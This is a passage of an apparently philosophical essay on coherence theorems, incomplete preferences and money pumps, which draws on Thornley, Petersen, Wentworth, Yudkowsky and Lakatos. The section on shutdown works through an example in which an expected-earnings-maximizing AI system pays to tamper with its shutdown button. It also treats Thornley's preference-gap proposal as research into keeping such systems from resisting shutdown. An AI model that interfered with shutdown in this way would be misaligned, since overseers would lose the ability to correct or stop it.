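Agents that don't know what offers will come face a further problem. A commenter on a later post described a woman who turns down her first suitor and finds that all the others are worse. Following Thornley's policy, she refuses them too and ends up alone. If she can't compare being single with being married to any of them, she has not done worse by her own standards. Thornley assumes that agents know their trades in advance, which excludes this case, but real agents rarely do.

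A commenter called DaemonicSigil described an agent that pays to remove options. Suppose an agent values a banana at somewhere between $2 less and $2 more than an apple, and can't be more precise. It has an apple and $2, and expects to exchange the apple and $1 for a banana tomorrow. Today someone offers to cancel that exchange for $2. If the agent pays, it will have an apple and no money. If it doesn't, it will end up with a banana and $1. It has a gap between these results, so it may pay. But it could have kept the apple and the $2 by refusing tomorrow's exchange.

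Thornley's policy as first stated does not prevent this loss. It restricts what an agent does after turning something down, and this agent has not turned anything down yet. The agent can avoid the loss by comparing whole plans, since ending up with an apple is strictly worse than ending up with an apple and $2.

The same example helps to answer Yudkowsky's remark about passing up free money. Eapi had said that an agent with a gap between an apple and a banana need not refuse to exchange the apple for a banana and $10,000. Eapi added that refusing $9,999 but accepting $10,000 would not reveal a secret exchange rate, because the agent could have different buying and selling prices, as a dealer does. The agent with the $2 range behaves this way. It always accepts a banana for its apple if it also gets more than $2, and it accepts the reverse trade on the same terms. Between these two thresholds,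 its preferences permit either answer. It always prefers a free dollar, because that is better at every value in its range.

Some agents with gaps have no such limit. If we add dollars as a third item in the basket of Eapi's fruit agent, no amount of money makes up for a missing apple, so the agent may refuse the $10,000. It still prefers having an extra dollar if it loses no fruit. By contrast, Eapi's example of an ordinary maximizer, whose utility is the smaller of its apple and banana counts, may turn down a free apple when it has one of each.

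Two offers together are a harder test. Suppose the agent with the $2 range has an apple, and someone offers it a banana and $1 for the apple, then an apple and another $1 for the banana. Each exchange falls inside its gap, so it may refuse the first and keep the apple. If it knew about both offers, it has missed a result it prefers, an apple and $2, while following Thornley's original policy throughout.

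If the offers were a surprise, the loss is weaker evidence against the agent. An expected-utility maximizer that valued a banana at $1.50 less than an apple would also refuse the first offer, and would never receive the second.

### Choosing among whole plans

In 2023 Sami Petersen proved that agents that choose in this more careful way can avoid dominated plans without having complete preferences. Roughly, such an agent considers the plans available at the start, sets aside any that it strictly disprefers to another, and keeps following one of those that remain. He made no assumption about the size or complexity of the decision problem.

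In the example with two offers, the rule excludes keeping the apple. It leaves two plans, one that ends with an apple and $2 and one that ends with a banana and $1. The agent has a gap between these and may follow either, and its preferences remain as incomplete as before.

Petersen also examined whether gaps survive in practice. Steiner and Bushnaq's objection suggests that an agent that keeps to its plans might end up acting as if it had no gaps, which Petersen calls trammelling. He found that this effect is bounded for agents that are unaware of some of the choices ahead of them. Such an agent may be so wrong about its situation that it gives zero probability to something that then happens. It will make mistakes, but so would an agent with complete preferences in the same situations, so Petersen attributes the mistakes to what the agent knows rather than to its gaps.

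The result shows that arguing from avoiding dominated strategies to completeness requires something like Gustafsson's principle. It doesn't rebut Gustafsson, because he objects to following a plan chosen earlier.

### Committees and contracts

John Wentworth argued for taking incomplete preferences seriously in "Why Subagents?" (2019). He described agents as committees of subagents, each with its own utility function. A committee makes an exchange only if no subagent objects. Nobody can money-pump such a committee, because no series of exchanges that every subagent accepts can leave all of them worse off. But the committee as a whole need not have a utility function, and what it ends up with can depend on the order of the offers.

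Eapi's fruit agent is a committee of two, one counting apples and the other counting bananas. An agent with more gaps in its preferences may need a larger committee. The smallest number of members that can reproduce a given set of preferences is called the order dimension.

Wentworth later changed his view. In "Why Not Subagents?" (2023), he and David Lorell argued that the members of such a committee would often have reason to make contracts with each other, and that these contracts would make the committee's preferences complete.

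Suppose the committee has an apple and a banana, and expects to be offered either three bananas for the apple or three apples for the banana, with equal probability. Each member judges a gamble by the average amount of its own fruit. If each can veto an exchange, the apple member blocks the first offer and the banana member blocks the second, so the committee refuses both. If they agree beforehand to accept whichever offer comes, each has equal chances of gaining three of its own fruit and losing one, for an average gain of one. Refusing both offers is therefore a dominated plan.

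Once its members have agreed, the committee behaves as if an apple were worth some fixed number of bananas between one third and three, so it begins to look like a utility maximizer with complete preferences. But the contract has to be binding, because the apple member would rather block the offer of bananas when it arrives. The committee avoids the dominated plan only by sticking to an agreement that one member now regrets, which is close to what Gustafsson says a rational agent has no reason to do.

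Petersen replied that Wentworth and Lorell had assumed an agent that looks only one step ahead and keeps a default option unless it strictly prefers something else. This is much like Bewley's rule. An agent that chose among whole plans could avoid the dominated plan without completing its preferences. In the fruit example, it could accept both offers, or commit to accepting only the first or only the second. None of these three plans dominates another.

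In a discussion with Thornley, Wentworth also objected that small examples rely on the unstated assumption that most trades will never happen. He expected the counterexamples to matter much less in a larger world with many chances to trade. Petersen answered that his results hold for decision problems of any size.

The umbrella example suggests that both sides are partly right. If an agent knows all its future choices and can randomize, every undominated plan can be justified by some fixed exchange rate between apples and bananas. So if an agent planned its entire life at the outset, an observer could describe it as a maximizer without inventing a utility function over histories. This supports Wentworth's expectation for an agent with very good foresight. But the agent's preferences don't determine the exchange rate. Two identical agents could follow plans with different rates, and one agent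 could use different rates in two problems that it did not foresee together. In either case, a prediction based on a single utility function would fail.

### A game with an unknown number

Even an agent with no preference gaps can avoid weakly dominated strategies without maximizing expected utility. *Let's look for coherence theorems* considers single-player games with infinitely many turns and a hidden state that affects the result. One might conjecture that every strategy in these games that is not weakly dominated maximizes expected utility for some probabilities and some utilities that respect the ranking of outcomes, but the post gives a counterexample.

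In the counterexample, the hidden state is a whole number. The player can pass, which gives a neutral outcome, or play. If she plays, she picks a number by counting up by one each turn until she stops. She loses if her number matches the hidden one and wins otherwise. Winning is better than passing, which is better than losing.

No strategy dominates passing, because any number she picks could be the hidden one, and then she would lose. But passing never maximizes expected utility. Suppose losing is a million times as bad as winning is good. She should then play if she can find a number with a probability below 1 in 1,000,001. At least one of the first 1,000,002 numbers must meet this condition, since their probabilities can't add up to more than 1. The same reasoning gives her a number worth picking however bad losing is.

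A player who always passes is therefore not dominated, but she does not maximize expected utility, even though she can compare all three outcomes. The example works only with infinitely many numbers. With only ten equally likely numbers, passing would be optimal if losing were at least nine times as bad as winning is good.

The post gives infinity a smaller role than this, because it looks for a true version of the conjecture by limiting the number of turns. It derives the result for single-turn games from the complete class theorem and leaves open whether the result holds for games with a fixed maximum length. But a player who could name any whole number in one turn would face the same problem, so the single-turn result must also limit her choices or the possible hidden states.

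One commenter thought the definition of dominance was too strict because it lets someone refuse every bet that could possibly lose, however good the odds, and so pass up free money. The post's author replied that a coherence theorem is supposed to prove that there are odds in the first place.

Randomization strengthens the commenter's point. Suppose the player already has utilities, with losing a million times as bad as winning is good, and picks at random among the first 2,000,002 numbers. Whatever the hidden number is, her chance of losing is at most 1 in 2,000,002, and her expected utility is at least half that of a certain win. Picking this way therefore strictly dominates passing, measured by expected utility in each state. So the counterexample works against a theorem that starts only from a ranking of outcomes, but not against one that already assumes utilities for gambles. However,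 a theorem that assumes those utilities assumes much of what a coherence theorem was supposed to establish.

One example from the same discussion is an agent that gathers energy but cannot compare having it at one time with having it at another. Such an agent could avoid domination by doing well at a single moment and neglecting all the others. The commenter proposed limiting the number of incomparable outcomes relative to the complexity of the world, and expected that undominated strategies would then come close to maximizing utility. Nobody in the discussion proved this, but the example gives some support to Yudkowsky's complaint that an agent can avoid counting as dominated by having no preference about the matter.

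### Preferences about being shut down

Thornley has a practical reason for defending agents with gaps. People who worry about advanced AI expect many goal-directed systems to resist being switched off, because a system that is off can't pursue its goals. He proposes training systems to have preferences between two outcomes only if they run for the same length of time in both, and to have gaps otherwise.

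Suppose a system earns money, and its operators have a 90% chance of shutting it down after one day and a 10% chance of shutting it down after two. If it leaves the shutdown button alone, it earns $2 in a one-day run and $5 in a two-day run. For $1, it can interfere with the button and cut the chance of early shutdown to 10%. A system that maximizes expected earnings will interfere, because its expected earnings are 0.1 × $1 + 0.9 × $4 = $3.70 if it interferes and 0.9 × $2 + 0.1 × $5 = $2.30 if it doesn't.

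Thornley's system compares the two actions separately for each run length. Interfering leaves it with $1 instead of $2 in a one-day run and $4 instead of $5 in a two-day run. It earns less in both, and it doesn't count a longer run as compensation, so it leaves the button alone. It can still be useful, because it prefers earning more to earning less within each length.

Indifference would not work as well as a gap. If the system were indifferent between earning $2 in one day and $5 in two, and its preferences were transitive, it would strictly prefer $6 in two days to $2 in one. It would then have a reason to pay for a longer run. A system with a gap between the first two options can still lack a preference when the $5 is raised to $6.

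In 2024 Thornley and colleagues trained simple agents in small grid worlds with a reward that shrank if an agent kept choosing runs of the same length. The agents learned to vary the length while pursuing their goal effectively at each length. In a 2025 paper, Thornley proved that, under some further conditions, an agent with preferences of the proposed kind ignores the probabilities of different lengths when it chooses. The grid worlds are far simpler than the systems he is worried about, and the proof does not show whether training can produce such preferences in those systems.

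The debate about committees matters here because a system might start paying to avoid shutdown if planning led it to act as if one extra day were worth a fixed amount of money. Wentworth and Lorell's argument suggests this could happen, while Petersen's result on trammelling gives some reason to think the effect would be limited.

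## Whether the rock is a fair counterexample

Yudkowsky introduced the rock to ridicule a style of refutation, and neither he nor Thornley set that refutation out in full. As an argument, it would run:

1. The rock cannot be represented as maximizing expected utility.
2. The rock never pursues a dominated strategy.
3. So it is false that everything that cannot be represented as maximizing expected utility is liable to pursue dominated strategies.

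The conclusion follows if both premises are true. Whether they are true depends on the rock's preferences, on whether a utility function must match those preferences or only fit the rock's behaviour, and on the standard for calling one result better than another.

| Description of the rock | It can't be represented as a maximizer | It pursues no dominated strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Constant utility | False | True |
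| No preferences, and a utility function must match them | True | True |
| No preferences, but a utility function need only fit behaviour | False | True |
| No preferences, a utility function must match them, and money decides what is better | True | False, if it leaves a free dollar |

The argument succeeds only in the second row. A rock with constant utility maximizes expected utility, so it isn't evidence about what happens to things that don't maximize it.

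The third row is easy to overlook because a constant function fits everything a rock does, even if the rock compares nothing. The same ambiguity came up in a recent online discussion of a theorem about choice rules. The theorem reconstructs a ranking from the options a rule permits, and two options rank as equally good if the rule permits both. Someone who couldn't compare the options and picked one arbitrarily would be assigned the same ranking. The participants agreed that the theorem therefore shows only that people who follow such a rule behave as if they had a complete ranking. One of them thought that arguments from dominated strategies have the same limit, because they don't specify a procedure for deciding.

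If a utility function only has to fit an agent's behaviour, a rock can't be a counterexample, but neither can anything else once utility functions may depend on whole histories. The claim about dominated strategies is more interesting if a utility function has to match the agent's preferences.

### A claim about everything and a claim about agents

If the rock has no preferences, the second premise is true only vacuously. The rock never passes up an option it strictly prefers, because it has no strict preferences.

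Suppose someone claims that every unlocked house is liable to lose something to thieves. An unlocked house with nothing in it is a counterexample. The claim covers every unlocked house, so it doesn't matter that this one is safe only because it is empty. But the example doesn't show that locks are useless, because it is no evidence against the narrower claim that every unlocked house containing valuables is liable to lose some.

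A rock with no preferences likewise refutes the claim that everything that isn't a maximizer is liable to be dominated, but it has no bearing on the same claim about agents that want something. Thornley's first premise is about agents, so whether the rock refutes it depends on whether a rock counts as an agent.

People who want coherence theorems to be informative should welcome the exclusion of rocks. One defender of coherence arguments, responding to the view that these arguments fit any system, said that the theorems do not apply "nontrivially" to arbitrary systems and might therefore still help identify which systems are dangerous.

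### Lakatos on monsters

Restricting a claim after someone has found a counterexample can look like cheating. In *Proofs and Refutations (I)*, the philosopher Imre Lakatos (1963) explored when it really is cheating, through an imaginary classroom discussion of a formula about polyhedra, vertices − edges + faces = 2. A cube fits the formula because it has 8 vertices, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2.

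A pupil called Alpha then proposes a cube with a smaller cubic hollow inside it, for which the total is 4. Another pupil, Delta, calls this a monster, not a polyhedron. Alpha offers two tetrahedra that share an edge, for which the total is 3, and later a picture frame, for which it is 0. Each time, Delta adds a clause to the definition of a polyhedron and insists that it was always part of the concept. Alpha sarcastically suggests defining a polyhedron as a system of polygons for which the formula holds, which would settle the dispute and leave nothing to investigate. The teacher calls Delta's method monster-barring and objects that it can get rid of any counterexample by an "always ad hoc redefinition".

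The condition that an agent must care about something was in print before Yudkowsky mentioned the rock. Grace opened her version of the coherence argument with it in 2021, and Savage had excluded total indifference with his fifth postulate decades earlier. Replying that a rock isn't an agent therefore differs from what Delta does, though it may sound similar, because Delta adds his clauses only after he has seen the counterexamples. The condition also has a purpose apart from saving the theorem, since an agent that cares about nothing cannot do badly by its own standards.

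The case for leaving completeness unstated is weaker. The formal theorems assume it, but informal statements of the coherence argument often left it out, and Shah defended this by saying that nobody lists every assumption. Lakatos's teacher is stricter with himself when a pupil refutes a step of his proof. He considers replying that he had meant something narrower, but decides that this would be dishonest and openly replaces the step.

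*Proofs and Refutations (I)* also separates two kinds of counterexample. A local counterexample breaks a step in a proof, and a global one breaks the claim being proved. An ordinary cube is a local counterexample but not a global one, because it breaks a step in the teacher's first proof although the formula is true of cubes. The universally indifferent agent is likewise only a local counterexample to von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. It breaks the usual method of constructing utilities, which needs a best outcome strictly better than the worst, but the theorem is still true of it. A rock with no preferences is both a local and a global counterexample to the claim about dominated strategies, because it breaks the step that assigns utilities to results and is an exception to the claim itself.

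Lakatos describes other responses later in the dialogue. One can exclude the type of case that caused trouble, or retreat to a class of cases where the claim seems safe. A more careful response is to find the step of the proof that the counterexample breaks and make that step a condition of the theorem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) notes that something rather like the refuted claim often survives this process, with sharper concepts.

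### Ways to restrict the claim

The mildest restriction limits the claim to things with at least one strict preference. This is principled, because an option is dominated only if another is strictly better, and it excludes the rock unless we give the rock a utility function that rewards lying still. But the claim is still false, because the woman with the egg and the album has a strict preference and can avoid domination even though no single utility function represents her preferences. If she makes only one choice, she can do this by never taking the egg alone when the egg with a dollar is available. For a series of choices, she also needs something like Thornley's policy.

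Thornley, posting online as EJT, discussed an agent whose goal applied only to plans that had passed a check. He wrote that such an agent must prefer some plan A+ to some plan A if it is to be useful, but that its preferences might still be incomplete. A useful agent therefore differs from the rock, which prefers no option to any other, even if the agent's preferences are incomplete.

A second restriction covers only agents that value some resource, so that an extra dollar is always an improvement if nothing else changes. This restriction can also be justified without appealing to the rock, because a money pump needs something for the exploiter to take. But it leaves out a hermit who wants to own nothing, even though his preferences may be coherent. It also still allows agents with gaps in their preferences. Someone who values a banana at between $2 less and $2 more than an apple always wants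 another dollar, and can avoid dominated plans by comparing whole plans.

A stronger version would require every exchange to have an exact price, meaning that for any X and Y, adding some sum of money to Y would make it exactly as good as X. If transitivity holds and more money is always better, then X is better than Y when that sum is positive, equally good when it is zero, and worse when it is negative. The agent can then compare every pair, so its preferences are complete. The stronger version therefore excludes agents with gaps in their preferences, but only by assuming completeness in another form.

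Yudkowsky suggested a third restriction when he asked for an example of a powerful thing that could steer the future and was neither Bayesian nor dominated. It makes sense to focus on such things, since they are the ones people worry about. But no step in the complete class theorem uses an agent's power, so the proof doesn't support this restriction, which only retreats to cases where the claim seems safe. Whether agents with gaps fall inside the restriction depends on what "powerful" means. If it means being able to bring about many different outcomes under many conditions, an agent with gaps might qualify, and someone would have to find out whether such agents can be built. If an agent counts as powerful only when it never acts as though it had a gap, the restriction is the same as Alpha's sarcastic definition.

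The condition that the proof itself needs is completeness.

| Restriction | Is a rock with no preferences excluded? | Are agents with gaps excluded? | Is the claim then true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one strict preference | Yes | No | No |
| An extra dollar is always better | Yes | No | No |
| Complete and transitive preferences | Yes | Yes | Yes, where the complete class theorem applies |
| Powerful enough to steer the future | Yes | Depends on the meaning of "powerful" | No theorem settles it |

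By Lakatos's standard, completeness is the best of these conditions because it comes from the step of the argument that fails. But a defender who requires completeness in order to exclude the rock must also exclude the woman with the egg and the album. She is much harder to dismiss as a pathological case, because she wants many things and can act sensibly on her preferences.

*Lakatos as Dialectical Realist* (2009) lists what Lakatos thought mathematicians should do after a counterexample has led to an improved theorem. They should look for the new condition in the proofs of other theorems, in case it turns out to be important. They should also recheck results they had accepted as consequences of the original claim, and use the counterexamples as new examples that open up fields of inquiry.

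Other proofs also use completeness, which appears in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, Savage's first postulate and Gustafsson's money pumps for the other axioms. The predictions that advanced AI systems will gather resources and resist shutdown need rechecking. Agents with gaps in their preferences have also led to further research, including Petersen's work on planning and Thornley's proposal about shutdown. The rock has not led to comparable work, which is another reason to treat it differently from these agents.

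### Whether agents with gaps escape as rocks do

Yudkowsky would reply with his charge that agents with gaps in their preferences escape domination only as rocks do, by having no preferences where a loss would count.

The charge is strongest for agents with many gaps in their preferences. An agent counts as dominated only where it has a strict preference, so deleting preferences can remove dominated choices but never add any. Deleting every preference gives us the rock, which passes every test. An agent that has lost half its preferences faces an easier test than one that has lost none, and its success may tell us little about how well it acts.

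The more things an agent cares about without weighing them against each other, the smaller the share of trades that leave it worse off by its own preferences, and the more it resembles a rock in that respect. Eapi's fruit agent, for example, prefers one basket to another only if the first has at least as much of every fruit and more of some. If baskets hold up to ten apples and ten bananas, the agent can rank about 58% of the pairs of different baskets. With a third kind of fruit, the share falls to about 32%, and with ten kinds, it is less than 1 pair in 200. The agent could then give up ninety pieces of fruit, ten of each of nine kinds, for one piece of the tenth kind, and by its own preferences it would be no worse off.

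Thornley had already answered that the rock is the wrong limiting case. The commenter keith_wynroe protested that Thornley was discussing agents with definite preferences. The commenter conceded that the framing of "there are no coherence theorems" was needlessly provocative, but could not tell what Yudkowsky's objection was, and asked whether he meant that such agents could be money-pumped after all or that they were impossible.

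Yudkowsky seems to have meant that the test is too lenient, rather than either of these. Eapi's reply addresses that complaint more directly. Eapi found money pumps the most persuasive coherence arguments because they are "essentially tiny selection theorems for agents in adversarial environments". They identify which agents lose out when others try to exploit them, and having incomplete preferences does not by itself make an agent one of these. Eapi also asked for a case in which an agent that isn't a maximizer turns down free money and looks bad by comparison with another agent. That other agent could not be a maximizer that has reckless preferences or pays little attention to uncertainty.

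The replies are right that escaping domination is an achievement for an agent with gaps in a way that it isn't for a rock, because the fruit agent could fail by throwing away an apple for nothing. Its gaps also excuse only some trades. If a trade is a loss at every exchange rate that gives each fruit some value, the agent already prefers not to make it. Giving up ninety pieces of fruit for one is a loss at most exchange rates, but it is a gain if that one piece is worth more than the other ninety together. To criticize trades like this one, Yudkowsky needs a reason from outside the agent's preferences to favor some exchange rates over others.

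He is still right that avoiding domination can be a small achievement. With ten kinds of fruit, an agent has few ways to fail, so we can predict little about what it will do from knowing that it is undominated. This limits what Thornley's examples show about capable agents, but it doesn't mean that such agents must be dominated.

A later essay, *Superintelligence isn't Approximated by a Rational Agent*, tries to give Yudkowsky the example he asked for. In it, a scientist is deciding whether to search for alien life. The search might lead to an invasion, a peaceful first contact, or a Nobel Prize and nothing else, and she sees no difference in how well the evidence supports them. She ranks these outcomes very differently, so the essay concludes that searching has no single place in her ranking and that her preferences are incoherent. Yet if she values the search itself, she loses nothing by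 choosing it. The essay adds that superintelligent systems would resemble her, because making discoveries requires goals whose results nobody can know in advance.

The example is not convincing. Every gamble has outcomes that rank differently, and a maximizer handles this by weighting each outcome by its probability. If the scientist can't assign probabilities, she may have a gap in her preferences between searching and not searching, which is the kind of case Thornley had already described. If she values the search enough to ignore its consequences, a simple utility function represents her. The essay acknowledges in a note that her choice is compatible with coherent utility functions. It also avoids the charge of domination by dropping her preferences about an alien invasion where they might count against her, which is just what Yudkowsky complained about.

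### Theorems and predictions

A single exception refutes a theorem, but not a prediction about which agents people will build. The commenter Max H accepted that only some agents can be represented as expected-utility maximizers, and asked which group the interesting agents belong to. He thought the theorems and money-pump arguments "strongly hint, but do not prove" that the interesting agents are maximizers. He expected that anyone who tried to build, find or evolve the most powerful agent they could, without a precise understanding of how agents work, would probably end up with something very close to a maximizer.

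Thornley replied that this could well be right. He wanted to argue against a different prediction, that if people did create a powerful agent that was not a maximizer, the coherence arguments would make it likely to become one later. Max H's prediction is about what careless development tends to produce, so developers could still deliberately aim for something else. If the prediction that Thornley rejects were true, doing so might not help for long.

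The rock is not evidence against either prediction, because it isn't a plausible candidate for the most powerful agent people can build. Agents with gaps in their preferences are relevant to both predictions, because they show that a capable agent can avoid losses without completing its preferences. This weakens one reason to expect a capable agent to become a maximizer, but it doesn't settle whether agents with gaps would be harder to build.

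Max H suggested that agents with gaps in their preferences may be more complex than maximizers, since they need foresight and a policy to avoid dominated strategies. He took this as a sign that the usual assumptions point to something simple that nearly all advanced agents would share, even if there are odd exceptions. Eapi also wondered whether agents with gaps might be more complex, but asked what advantage a maximizer would have if someone put both kinds in a simulated world and increased their intelligence, how it would defeat the other agent, and how confident anyone should be that it would. The discussion contains no experiment or model that answers these questions. Simplicity is some reason to expect maximizers, but it is weak evidence about systems whose designers might deliberately choose the more complex option.

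Lakatos's later work on science suggests how to judge such a prediction as people revise it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought scientists could reasonably keep a theory that had run into trouble, as astronomers kept Newton's after they found that Mercury's orbit did not fit. But the revised versions have to predict new and unexpected facts, and some of those predictions have to come true. If someone built a capable system with lasting gaps, a defender could always answer that it was not powerful enough yet. By Lakatos's standard, that answer would be reasonable only if it came with a new prediction, such as that systems with gaps would fail at a specific task.

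### Whether incoherent agents have a reason to change

People who predict that agents will become maximizers often assume that an incoherent agent would want to fix itself. Grace has questioned this assumption, although she defends the link between coherence and goal-directedness. She considers Arbital's example of someone whose preferences among pizza toppings form a cycle, and who loses a penny in a series of changes that brings him back to the topping he started with. Grace points out that he regarded every change as an improvement. She asks why, in deciding whether to reform his preferences, he should take the lost penny more seriously than the series of improvements.

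Grace develops the point with prices. Suppose an agent is indifferent between an apple and $1, and also between an apple and $2. It can trade $2 for an apple and then the apple for $1, or the reverse, and each trade will seem fair to it. If it also considers a loaf of bread worth $2, the loaf is implicitly worth both one apple and two. Grace suggests that the inconsistency spreads from one good to the next until the agent is implicitly indifferent between everything. She compares this to logic, where any statement follows from a contradiction. Such an agent could justify becoming less coherent as easily as becoming more coherent.

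If this is right, a slightly inconsistent agent is close to the universally indifferent rock, which has no reason to prefer any change to any other. But the argument chains her indifferences together, which assumes that indifference is transitive, and hers isn't. She still strictly prefers $2 to $1. After trading $2 for an apple and the apple for $1, she has something she likes less than what she started with, and she can recognize this without deciding how much an apple is worth. That gives her some reason to change, but it doesn't settle which price she should give up, so Grace is right that her preferences alone don't determine how she should reform.

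Grace was tentative about the argument, and thought the inconsistency might in some cases stay within a limited range of goods. She also observed that slightly incoherent people don't seem to regard themselves as indifferent to everything, and that people seem to become more coherent over time. She wanted to understand the practical pressures behind this before applying the idea to alien AI minds.

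A rock with no preferences violates completeness, but it has no reason to fill in the missing comparisons, because doing so would not get it anything it wants. Becoming indifferent between all options would make it coherent without making it better off. An agent with incomplete preferences that already avoids dominated plans also has no losses to avoid by completing them, although it might have other reasons to do so.

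Pressure can also come from outside the agent, whatever its own reasons. Developers discard systems that waste money, and competitors may exploit systems that can be money-pumped. A rock wastes little and offers competitors little to exploit, but a developer who wants a system to do something will reject one that behaves like a rock. The developer will therefore favour a system that acts as if it strictly preferred some results to others, but may never have a reason to make it compare every pair of results.
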